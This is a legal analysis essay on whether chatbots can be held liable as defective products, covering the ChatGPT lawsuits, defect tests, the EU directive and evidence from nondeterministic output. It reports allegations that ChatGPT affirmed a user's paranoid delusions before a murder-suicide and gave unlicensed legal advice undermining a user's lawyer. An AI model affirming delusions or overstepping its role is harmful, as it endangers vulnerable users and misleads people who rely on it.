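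In another respect, chatbot companies are in a weaker position than Meta. Section 230, a US statute, protects platforms from liability for what other people post, but the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner considers that defence hard to sustain when the company's own model generated the text. Meta says it expects to overturn the K.G.M. ruling on appeal, so even the social media precedent is unsettled.

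### The cases against ChatGPT

In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together twelve suits from four California counties against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The plaintiffs allege that the chatbot is a defective product that caused psychological harm and deaths. The defects they list include a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms and a tendency to affirm whatever the user feels. The order only coordinated the cases and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, so despite the proceeding's title, it did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. According to the National Law Review, OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service".

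*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported in October that lawyers expected four more suits to join the group. Eight states sued OpenAI separately that week, as Florida had done in June. The eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and a court can judge that accusation without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product.

Even an early ruling for the San Francisco plaintiffs might not settle whether a chatbot is a product. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a California judge tentatively held that the plaintiffs could proceed simply because they had alleged that Uber's app was a product, and left the question of proof for later. The judge also noted that a written trial court ruling sets no precedent, so the 2023 social media decision does not bind the court in San Francisco.

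Two courts could also classify the same chatbot differently. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after months of conversations in which, according to the complaints, ChatGPT confirmed his paranoid beliefs. His mother's estate sued in state court, in one of the twelve coordinated cases, and his own estate brought *Lyons v. OpenAI* in federal court. Both estates rely partly on strict liability. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because the cases overlapped, but he refused on April 13, 2026.

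According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, Seeborg reasoned that whether the model encourages delusions in a way that leads to violence against others is not necessarily the same question as whether it does so in a way that leads to suicide. Seeborg did not consider whether ChatGPT is a product.

No court appears to have decided that question by early December 2026. OpenAI raised it in October, when it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. According to the summary in Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, "much less a defective one".

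### The best case for each classification

The strongest argument for treating a chatbot as a product is based on what the company distributes. It can give millions of users the same model, instructions and filters, even though the answers they receive differ. Slot machines are products even though each spin differs. The usual reasons for strict liability also apply, because users cannot inspect the system, while the company can test it on a large scale and spread the cost of injuries through its prices. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* makes a similar case for social media features, and argues that California should modernise its law as it did for consumer goods a century ago.

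Supporters of "service" can reply that the company never hands anything over. It runs the model on its own servers, changes it at will and responds to each request individually, much as a doctor or lawyer does. Doctors are not liable for a wrong diagnosis if a competent doctor could have made the same one, and that standard suits a system whose answers vary. A court in Hangzhou, China, has taken the service view. The comparison with doctors is weaker when one fault in a model affects many users, since a doctor's error usually harms one patient.

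Treating a chatbot as a professional can also create new grounds for liability, because a licensing rule can prohibit unlicensed advice even when it is correct. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence. ChatGPT had given legal advice to a user, Dela Torre, and told her that her lawyer was wrong.

Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* recasts the complaint as a design claim. It says the defect is ChatGPT's failure to refuse, which it compares to the endless scrolling in the Meta cases. The design theory and the unlicensed-practice theory can support each other. Both require the insurer to show what ChatGPT told this user, but the design theory also requires it to show what OpenAI could have built instead.

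One can argue that chatbot output is speech because text can inform or comfort a reader whoever or whatever wrote it. Companies that had to pay damages for harmful text might also block lawful discussion of illness, drugs or suicide. A company could answer Barrett's question about human choice by pointing to the decisions it made in training the model. But the more it presents the output as its own expression, the harder it is to deny that it designed the behaviour that caused the harm.

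The product label seems to fit best the parts of a chatbot that all users share, and to fit worst the advice it gives to an individual user. A court could therefore apply strict liability to a missing safeguard and negligence to a wrong answer, as long as it could tell the two apart.

### How legislatures have answered

The EU has settled part of the question by statute. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software, even when people use it over the internet. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. But its preamble states that information is not a product, which preserves a distinction similar to Conway's. The EU's highest court had already made such a distinction in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice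 had a toxic reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be software under the directive, but its maker could still argue that the harm came from information.

The UK's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 defines a product as a "tangible item" that results from a method of production. A talking toy meets that definition, but a chatbot on a website does not, even if both use the same model. The Act lets ministers regulate product safety. A separate law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, governs compensation. It covers goods and electricity and does not mention software.

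US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. If enacted, it could settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, but courts would still have to decide whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes.

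## When a system that fails only sometimes is defective

Even if a court treats a chatbot as a product, an injured user must show that it was defective. US law recognises three kinds of defect: a flaw in a single unit, a flaw in the design that all units share, and an inadequate warning. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations does not clearly fit any of them.

### A faulty unit or a faulty design

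A unit has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's intended design, and the maker is then strictly liable. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. Courts adopted strict liability for such defects partly because a customer would struggle to prove what had gone wrong in the factory.

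A single dangerous answer from a chatbot resembles the cracked bottle in that the company did not want it, almost everyone else got a safe answer, and the user cannot find out what went wrong. But an engineer who examined the system afterwards would find nothing broken. The same weights produced the safe answers and the dangerous one, and the sampler was working as designed when it picked an unlikely word. If there is a flaw, it is that the design allows such answers, and every user faced that risk.

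AI systems can still have manufacturing defects. If a server loaded a damaged copy of the weights, or ran without a filter the company had specified, the system in use would depart from its design.

The label matters because courts judge designs more leniently. According to Sharkey, US law at first applied strict liability to any product that an ordinary consumer would consider unreasonably dangerous. When plaintiffs began to challenge whole designs, most courts started weighing a design's risks against its benefits, which is closer to negligence. If every bad answer is a design problem, strict liability in its original form will rarely apply to chatbots.

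Plaintiffs could reply that the company intended a chatbot that never gives dangerous answers, so each dangerous answer departs from the design. This argument relies on the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the 1998 summary of US product liability law, which defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026) criticises this rule. A company that adds a filter against dangerous answers shows that it intends to block them, so it could be strictly liable whenever the filter fails, while a competitor with no filter would face only a design claim, which is harder to prove. Geistfeld calls this problem the "perfection tax" and would remove it by asking whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers expect.

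### An invented example

Suppose that a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 1 of 10,000 conversations with people in crisis. The company could add a safeguard that cuts this to 1 in 50,000, but the safeguard would also wrongly refuse to continue 2% of the conversations. These figures are invented. Over a million crisis conversations, the safeguard would reduce the number of dangerous replies from 100 to 20 and wrongly cut off 20,000 conversations.

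| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous replies | 100 | 20 |
| Wrongful refusals | 0 | 20,000 |

The company decides against the safeguard, and a user is badly hurt after acting on one of the 100 dangerous replies. A manufacturing-defect claim would probably fail because the company knew the failure rate and released the chatbot anyway, so the unit matched the design.

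Under the consumer expectations test, the result depends on how the court describes the expectation. A person in crisis surely doesn't expect a chatbot to encourage self-harm. If the law protects that expectation, all 100 dangerous replies show a defect, and so do the 20 that remain with the safeguard. But if ordinary users know that chatbots sometimes go badly wrong, even the version without the safeguard might pass. Users don't have expectations precise enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 50,000.

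According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, consumers in malfunction cases have clear and settled expectations of how a product performs, and strict liability protects them because they cannot enforce those expectations through contracts or careful shopping. Drivers have such expectations about brakes, but chatbot users may not, because they have had only a few years to form them and companies keep changing the product.

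### Weighing the safeguard

The risk-utility test suits the example better, because a court can compare the two columns of the table. The safeguard prevents 80 dangerous replies and causes 20,000 refusals, or 250 for each dangerous reply it prevents. The safeguard is clearly worth having if a refusal merely annoys people, but the comparison is harder if a refusal leaves someone in crisis with nobody to talk to.

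Suppose one dangerous reply in ten leads to serious injury. The safeguard then prevents eight injuries per million conversations. It does more harm than good if more than eight of the 20,000 people it refuses, or 1 in 2,500, suffer equally serious harm because they didn't get help. Both sides would therefore need evidence about what people do after a refusal, which the chatbot's logs may not contain.

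The plaintiff can also propose a different safeguard. For example, a system that passed the conversation to a trained person might prevent the same 80 dangerous replies without leaving 20,000 people alone. Under the Restatement (Third), the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted this demanding rule, although a majority use some form of risk-utility test. According to Geistfeld's casebook, *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, most courts have built risk-utility into the consumer expectations test, so consumers may expect whatever level of safety the balance of risks and benefits supports.

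Either approach requires reliable figures. According to the formula for comparing two versions, a tester needs about 147,000 crisis conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. A large company could simulate that many, but few plaintiffs could pay for it.

The plaintiff must also show that the missing safeguard caused the injury. The safeguard would have stopped 80 of the 100 dangerous replies, so without further evidence there is an 80% chance that it would have stopped this one. That meets the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". If the safeguard would have stopped only 40 of the 100, none of the 100 plaintiffs would meet the standard, even though 40 of them would have been spared. Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026) summarises an interview in which Geistfeld compared AI cases to drug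 and toxic-exposure litigation for this kind of reason. Courts in those cases often know that a product raised the risk of harm but not whether it harmed the particular plaintiff.

If the company had installed the safeguard, 20 users would still have received dangerous replies. To win under the risk-utility test, those users would need to identify a better design than the one with the safeguard. If none exists, they bear their own losses.

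### What a warning can do

A company may also be liable for failing to warn of a risk that users would not notice for themselves. Most courts ask whether the warning was reasonable. Users who read "This chatbot can make mistakes" under the text box learn that they should check facts, but not that the chatbot might encourage them to hurt themselves. A more specific warning might lead a parent to keep a child off the service, but it would do less for a person already in crisis, who may not read it or be able to act on it.

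Sharkey points to a rule in the Restatement (Third) that requires sellers to warn of a substantial risk they discover, or reasonably should discover, after the sale. A chatbot company that stores conversations can keep measuring its failure rate, so it will struggle to claim that it didn't know about a risk. Sharkey would extend this duty to foundation-model suppliers whose customers make a model more dangerous. The precedent is *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the US Supreme Court held that a seller of bare-metal turbines could be responsible for failing to warn about asbestos parts that others added.

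### The EU's single test

Under European law, a court can find a product defective without deciding whether the fault lies in the unit or the design. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the preamble, in the text from the Council of the EU, this is the safety that the public at large may expect, whatever the injured person expected. A court must consider all the circumstances, including nine listed factors.

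Several of these factors would help the plaintiff in the crisis example. Reasonably foreseeable use includes conversations with distressed people, even if the company sells the chatbot as a writing assistant. The needs of the intended users would raise the standard for a chatbot offered as emotional support. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, the court must also consider any failure to do so. A company that sold the safeguard separately might therefore be liable for the 20 dangerous replies the safeguard missed.

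Geistfeld reasons that consumers who receive an adequate warning do not expect a product to eliminate all risk. The preamble gives warnings less weight than he does. It accepts that a product's presentation affects what people may expect, but says liability cannot be avoided "simply by listing all conceivable side effects".

Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This factor fits a chatbot that adapts to a user over months better than it fits random variation, since a model with fixed weights can give different answers without learning anything. But the preamble's reason for the rule is that the public expects software design to prevent hazardous behaviour, and that reason applies equally to a rare random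 failure.

The directive also changes which date's standards courts use to judge a product. They normally use the date the product reached the market, as with a ladder. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after that, they use the date that control ends, and control includes the ability to supply updates. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers never gives up control, so a court could judge the chatbot by the standards in force when the harm occurred.

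For the same reason, such a company usually cannot escape liability by proving that the defect appeared after release. The directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, from an update, or from the lack of an update necessary for safety. However, a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. If the company in the example added its safeguard in March, someone hurt in February could not win on that fact alone, but could use the test results to show how much safer the chatbot might have been.

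A change to a product can count as a substantial modification, which legally makes it a new product, if the change alters the product's original performance or purpose in an unforeseen way and raises its risk. The directive, as corrected in May 2026, covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive. A chatbot released in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if its maker substantially modified it in 2027. The directive does not set a failure rate at which a change becomes substantial.

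The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of non-professional data. A tenant who lost a home because a chatbot gave the wrong notice period could not claim for that loss under the directive, but might have a claim under national contract or negligence law.

### Failures that nobody could discover

A manufacturer can escape liability under the directive by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a manufacturer cannot rely on its own ignorance. If the manufacturer keeps control of a product, the relevant period includes the whole time it has that control.

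Almost no random output can be predicted individually, so the rule would rarely apply if a chatbot company could defend itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted the particular dangerous reply. In the crisis example, the company knew that about 100 conversations in a million would go wrong, but not which ones.

An English judge rejected a similar argument in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), a case about patients who caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood suppliers knew that some bags carried the virus but could not tell which. The judge held that the 1985 version of the defence did not cover a known risk, even if nobody could detect it in an individual bag. By that reasoning, a company cannot use the defence if it knows its system's failure rate, and probably cannot if it could have measured the rate with enough testing. The defence might still cover a new kind of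 failure that nobody had thought to look for.

The defence may also vary by country. Member states that already exclude it can keep doing so, and others can exclude it for specific types of product if they show a public interest and keep the measure proportionate.

### Is a model version a production series?

In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's highest court dealt with products that fail only sometimes. Two German health insurers sought compensation over pacemakers and implantable defibrillators. According to the law firm Noerr (2015), the devices came from groups with a raised risk of failure, but nobody had proved a malfunction in the individual device.

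The court ruled that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a judge may classify all of them as defective without proof that the particular product has the defect. Its reason, as quoted by Sanchez-Graells in *Don't skip a beat*, was the devices' "abnormal potential for damage". The manufacturer also had to pay to replace a defective device when replacement was necessary.

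Lawyers disagreed about how far the ruling extended. *Can a normally functioning medical device be a defective product?* (Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams, 2015) read it as limited to life-sustaining devices, but noted that national courts might go further. The law firm Hunton objected that the wording could cover any product, and asked whether a 1% chance of misreading the temperature would make every thermostat in a line of home thermostats defective. *Is There a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test?* (Bergkamp, 2015) also criticised the court for painting "with a broad brush".

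The new directive's preamble adopts the rule but ties it to products that carry especially high safety expectations, such as life-sustaining medical devices. A chatbot that a company markets to suicidal patients might fall under the rule, though a general chatbot probably does not.

*Where a medical device has a potential defect* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary of *Boston Scientific*, refers to "all products of the same model". This meant a model of pacemaker, but the idea would fit a version of an AI model even better. Some pacemakers in a bad series are sound, whereas all users of one chatbot version who send the same input under the same settings face the same chance of failure. If a court found that chance too high, it would hardly need to rely on *Boston Scientific* to conclude that the version was defective for everyone.

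The ruling could help more when the evidence comes from a slightly different system. Suppose a user was hurt on June 3, and an expert tested the chatbot on June 10, after the company had changed its hidden instructions. The two systems have the same name and weights but may have different failure rates. A court could treat them as one series only if the change was unlikely to affect the dangerous replies. If the name alone defined a series, companies could end one by renaming the model, or keep one going through changes that made the model far more dangerous.

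Chatbot users who received only safe replies would gain little from the ruling, because they can avoid the risk by no longer using the chatbot. A patient with a suspect pacemaker may need surgery to remove the risk, and a court can award compensation for the cost of that surgery.

### Judging the whole record or one answer

Some scholars would judge whether a system is defective by its overall performance. Under one proposal for self-driving cars, a manufacturer would satisfy its design duty if testing before sale showed that its fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. The court would not have to explain why a car made a particular turn. This approach suits nondeterministic systems because their failure rate can be stable even when individual outputs vary.

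Chatbots, however, lack an accepted equivalent of crashes per mile, and an average can hide a dangerous pattern. If teenagers had 10% of the conversations in the crisis example and received all 100 dangerous replies, the chatbot's failure rate for them would be 1 in 1,000. A court that looked only at the overall rate of 1 in 10,000 would miss the strongest evidence of a defect.

In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), Sharkey uses the regulation of medicines to answer critics who think that systems that learn need an entirely new kind of law. The FDA studies aggregate data before approving a drug, and lawsuits push manufacturers to keep looking for risks afterwards. Drugs also meet conditions in use that their trials did not cover, and product liability law has been able to handle this. The comparison is less exact for random failures, because a drug's effects vary mainly with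 the patient, whereas a chatbot can give the same person a safe answer and then a dangerous one. But in both cases courts can ask whether the maker measured the risk and acted on it.

In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), law professor Ryan Abbott proposed that if a supplier shows that an automated system is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge its harmful acts under negligence instead of strict liability. They would evaluate the computer's act rather than its design, asking whether a reasonable person would have acted the same way. Abbott wanted to encourage companies to automate tasks that machines do more safely than people.

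The result depends on whether a court compares rates or single acts. Suppose trained counsellors gave dangerous replies in 1 of 5,000 crisis conversations. The chatbot without the safeguard would give them half as often, and a court that compared rates might excuse the company even if the safeguard was cheap and would have prevented most of the harm. But a court that looked at the reply itself might find that no competent counsellor would have written it. Abbott's focus on the act points to the second result, so a company could still be liable for the strangest mistakes of a system with an excellent record.

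### Negligence, or liability without a defect

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main basis of liability for foundation models, but would expand it so that developers owe compensation for some economic and emotional injuries if a model's behavior closely resembled serious human wrongdoing. Ramakrishnan would also borrow product liability's malfunction doctrine, which lets a plaintiff use the accident itself as evidence that something was wrong. A chatbot that urged a user to commit suicide would be an obvious candidate for that doctrine.

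Developers sued for negligence may argue that they could not foresee the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, contends that courts should not excuse them merely because the exact chain of events was new or obscure. This argument is especially strong when developers have measured how often their system fails, because a company that expects 100 dangerous replies in a million conversations can foresee injuries without knowing who will be hurt.

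Choi proposes in *AI Malpractice* (2024) that the liability standard change as the field matures. Developers would face strict liability while AI is new and society can do without it. Later, courts could apply ordinary negligence where experts agree on good practice, and a professional malpractice standard where they do not. In malpractice cases, courts ask whether a practitioner followed an accepted approach, so this standard would protect a company that chose a defensible balance between dangerous replies and refusals.

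Negligence law does not compensate victims of unavoidable failures, so if the safeguard is the best anyone can build, users harmed by the remaining 20 dangerous replies get nothing. Many scholars have concluded that AI is usually too opaque for plaintiffs to prove negligence or a defect. Under standard theory, companies should then pay for all the harm their AI systems cause. Plaintiffs would still have to prove that the system caused their injury, but not that anyone could have designed it better.

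Geistfeld objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that this theory ignores what liability insurance would add to the cost of compensating people. The crisis example also suggests that a company that paid for every dangerous reply, but not for harm after a refusal, would have reason to refuse far too often. To correct this, courts would have to make the company pay for harmful refusals too, but someone the chatbot turned away would find it very hard to show that a conversation would have helped.

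The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, is drafting principles on liability for AI that may eventually guide US courts. The project's reporters, Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan, themselves disagree about whether to apply strict liability or negligence. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the principles will focus on bodily injury and property damage. They would cover a death after a dangerous reply but not purely psychological harm, which the EU directive covers if it is medically recognised.

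## Proving what a system did when its output cannot be reproduced

The injured person has to show what the system did, whatever test of defect a court applies. In an ordinary product case, an expert does this by reconstructing the failure. After a ladder collapses, an engineer examines the broken rung, loads an identical ladder until it fails the same way, and rules out other causes, such as misuse. For conventional software, the engineer reproduces the error by installing the same version and entering the same data.

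An expert who sends a chatbot the prompt that led to a dangerous reply may get a harmless one, but that doesn't show that the first reply was harmless. The expert therefore needs separate evidence of what the system produced on the day and how likely it was to produce something like that, both of which a reconstruction would have established. Records can show the first, and repeated runs can show the second.

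### Logs and repeated runs

If the company kept a log of the conversation, nobody has to reproduce the reply to prove what the system said. A user's screenshot may also be enough, though it can leave out earlier messages and is easier to fake than a log. An expert who tests the system later also needs everything else that shaped the reply, including the hidden instructions, any retrieved documents, the exact model version, the temperature setting and the filters. If the company also recorded the random seed and ran deterministic software, an engineer may be able to regenerate the same text on the same hardware.

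Without those precautions, the system will almost never produce the exact text again. If a reply has 100 word-pieces, and each has an 80% chance of following the ones before it, the probability of the whole text is 0.8^100, or about 1 in 5 billion. A company can't use this low probability to argue that the log must be wrong, because almost any other reply of that length would be similarly improbable. The expert has to count all replies with the same dangerous meaning, which requires a clear rule for deciding which replies to include.

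Suppose the expert restores the original version and settings, sends the logged conversation 1,000 times and gets 12 dangerous replies. The estimated failure rate for that conversation is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 2.1%. The expert can then switch on a safeguard that the company left out and repeat the test. If the count falls to 2, the safeguard would have prevented about five in six of the dangerous replies, which is good evidence that its absence caused the harm. The result is weak evidence about other conversations, which may have very different failure rates.

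If nobody kept a log, the company may argue that its engineers' failure to reproduce the reply shows it never happened. This argument is weak when failures are rare. If 500,000 people have similar conversations and 1 in 10,000 gets a dangerous reply, about 50 people will get one. An engineer who reran each of those 50 conversations 1,000 times would see no dangerous reply in about 45 of them. Reproducing the reply doesn't prove the user's account either, since someone who knew about the weakness could invent a complaint to match it.

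### When the model has been retired

AI companies often replace models within months, while a lawsuit can take years. If the company has deleted the old weights or lost the hidden instructions, an expert can test only a newer system, which may be safer or more dangerous than the old one. Users can't keep a copy themselves, because the model runs on the company's servers.

Under the preamble to the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person can generally sue until ten years after a product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to emerge. A company would need to preserve each version's weights, instructions, filters and serving software for that long, with a record of when each was in use. Even then, a test on newer hardware might give slightly different results, as it did in Suzuki's study of medical documents.

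### Two judges repeat a prompt

Judges have begun running such tests themselves. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a family trust case in the Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, New York, the beneficiary argued that the trustee, his aunt, should have sold a house in the Bahamas years earlier. His expert witness, Charles Ranson, estimated what $250,000 from an early sale would have earned in an investment fund and used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to cross-check his calculations. Ranson could not remember his prompt, name Copilot's sources or explain how it reached its answers.

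Judge Jonathan Schopf asked Copilot, on a court computer, what $250,000 invested in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth on January 31, 2021. It returned $949,070.97. The same question on two other court computers produced $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. Schopf accepted that the differences were not large, but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence.

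Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, and that the court should then hold a Frye hearing, in which New York judges decide whether the relevant field generally accepts a method. The ruling on AI did not decide the case, because he had already rejected Ranson's figures for other reasons, including that they used a start date more than three years too early.

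The three sums differ by only about 0.3%, but the question has one correct answer, so at least two were wrong. Schopf did not calculate the correct sum from the fund's past returns, so his test shows that Copilot was inconsistent but not how inaccurate it was. The test would not have detected an error if Copilot had given the same wrong answer all three times.

*Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the case needed no special rule for AI because experts must already "show their work", whether they use a spreadsheet or a chatbot. That seems right about disclosure, but even with the prompt, the other side may not be able to reproduce a chatbot's result as they could a spreadsheet's.

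A few weeks before *Weber*, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *United States v. Deleon* (2024). Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and the trial court had increased his sentence after finding that he had "physically restrained" a victim. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed that precedent required the court to uphold the increase, but he thought the precedent was wrong. He knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he tried language models.

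Newsom's prompt was "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" He asked ChatGPT once and Claude twice, and was surprised when Claude's second answer differed slightly from its first. He then asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each, opening a new chat every time.

The answers varied in length, wording and examples. Every answer from ChatGPT and Claude mentioned "physical force", "physical means" or "physical barriers". Some of Gemini's answers conveyed the idea only through examples such as tying someone up. One of Newsom's law clerks also ran the question at temperature 0 through OpenAI's developer tool and got much the same answer.

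Newsom concluded that the answers shared a "common core", namely that restraint requires bodily contact or a physical object. He came to see the variation as a strength, because people asked to define a phrase would also choose different words. He recommended using language models only to supplement dictionaries and other traditional tools.

The two judges reached different conclusions partly because a phrase can have many correct definitions, while a sum has one correct value. But Newsom's comparison with a survey of English speakers goes too far, because ten answers from one model show only what that model tends to write, which may not match ordinary usage. Ten runs is also a small sample. Even if all ten agree, the share of answers with a different meaning could be as high as about 26% (the 95% upper limit). Newsom himself called the experiment "little" and "not perfectly scientific".

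### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

Under the European Union's new directive, the injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but courts must make this easier. The rules are too new for any court to have applied them.

The claimant starts by presenting enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. Someone hurt after a dangerous reply might offer a screenshot and medical records. The court must then require the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets.

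According to the preamble, the company may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A court could probably, then, order a chatbot company to count the dangerous replies in its stored conversations. It is less clear whether a court could order the company to run an old model 1,000 times, because that would generate new evidence.

The directive then provides several presumptions, all of which the company can rebut.

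| What happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
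| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect, a causal link or both are likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

A company that deleted its logs before anyone complained may avoid the first presumption, because it can disclose only what it has. The preamble partly closes this gap. A court should presume a defect if EU or national law requires a product to log its operation and the product cannot do so. If no law requires a chatbot to keep such logs, its users could still lack evidence.

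The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A chatbot that urges a user to commit suicide might qualify, though one that gives a plausible but wrong medicine dose probably would not.

The presumption of causation could help a user when nobody kept a record of the conversation. If a court found a chatbot defective because it too often encouraged self-harm, and the user harmed himself after using it, the court might presume that the defect caused the harm. This gives the company a reason to keep logs, which it could use to rebut the presumption.

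The last presumption was written with technologies such as machine learning in mind. The claimant must argue that proof is excessively difficult but doesn't have to prove that difficulty or explain how the AI system works. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, which is a lower standard than the high degree of probability national courts often demand. Repeated runs could help, because the 12 dangerous replies in 1,000 would show what the system tends to do, but the court would still have to decide whether a 1.2% failure rate makes it defective.

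### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's narrower change, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The resulting statute, *California § 1714.46* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. A chatbot company therefore can't escape liability by arguing that its system produced a dangerous reply on its own.

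The company can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. It could argue, for example, that the user would have been hurt anyway or that nobody could have foreseen the failure. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted". A company may be able to use much the same evidence about randomness to argue that the failure was unforeseeable, though this will be less convincing if its own tests had measured the failure rate.

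The statute also doesn't help a plaintiff prove what the chatbot wrote. Unlike the EU directive, it creates no duty to disclose evidence and no presumption of defect or causation.

### The proposed US rule on AI evidence

Courts face a related problem when a party offers an AI system's output as evidence of some other fact, as Ranson did with his calculations. In federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule also covers an AI system that an expert relies on, but the law is less clear when the witness isn't an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) quotes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin says no evidence rule directly prevents such testimony.

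Proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability standards of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence. The judiciary published a draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice objected that the rule could also cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Other critics feared the cost of technical experts would favour richer litigants, and the Department of Justice thought Rule 702 was enough. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association argued that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

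In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts rule changes for the federal judiciary, revised the proposed rule but did not advance it. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

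According to the draft's explanatory note, judges are expected to consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes and "whether the output can be reproduced or audited". The note also suggests that an opponent might challenge the output by pointing to earlier inconsistencies, much as Schopf did by asking Copilot the same question on three computers. But reproducibility is only one consideration, so evidence from a nondeterministic system could still qualify if the system's error rate were low and well measured.

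The rule would probably not apply to the log of a dangerous reply in a product case, because the plaintiff offers the reply as the cause of the harm, not as a reliable opinion.

Rule 707 is not in force in late 2026, and its prospects look poor. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In June, the Standing Committee, which oversees the drafters, left the rule for further study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that a meeting with technical experts would follow on October 15. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

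### The English presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly. The presumption is rebuttable, as the expert witness body EWI explains. Once someone shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it worked. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. Parliament repealed that section around the turn of the century.

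The Post Office scandal showed how difficult that first step can be. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who ran local post offices, of theft, fraud and false accounting. The evidence came from Horizon, a faulty computer system. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024. The firm also notes that civil courts have no equivalent presumption. Subpostmasters could not challenge Horizon effectively because the Post Office had failed to disclose evidence, and a different presumption alone would not have fixed that.

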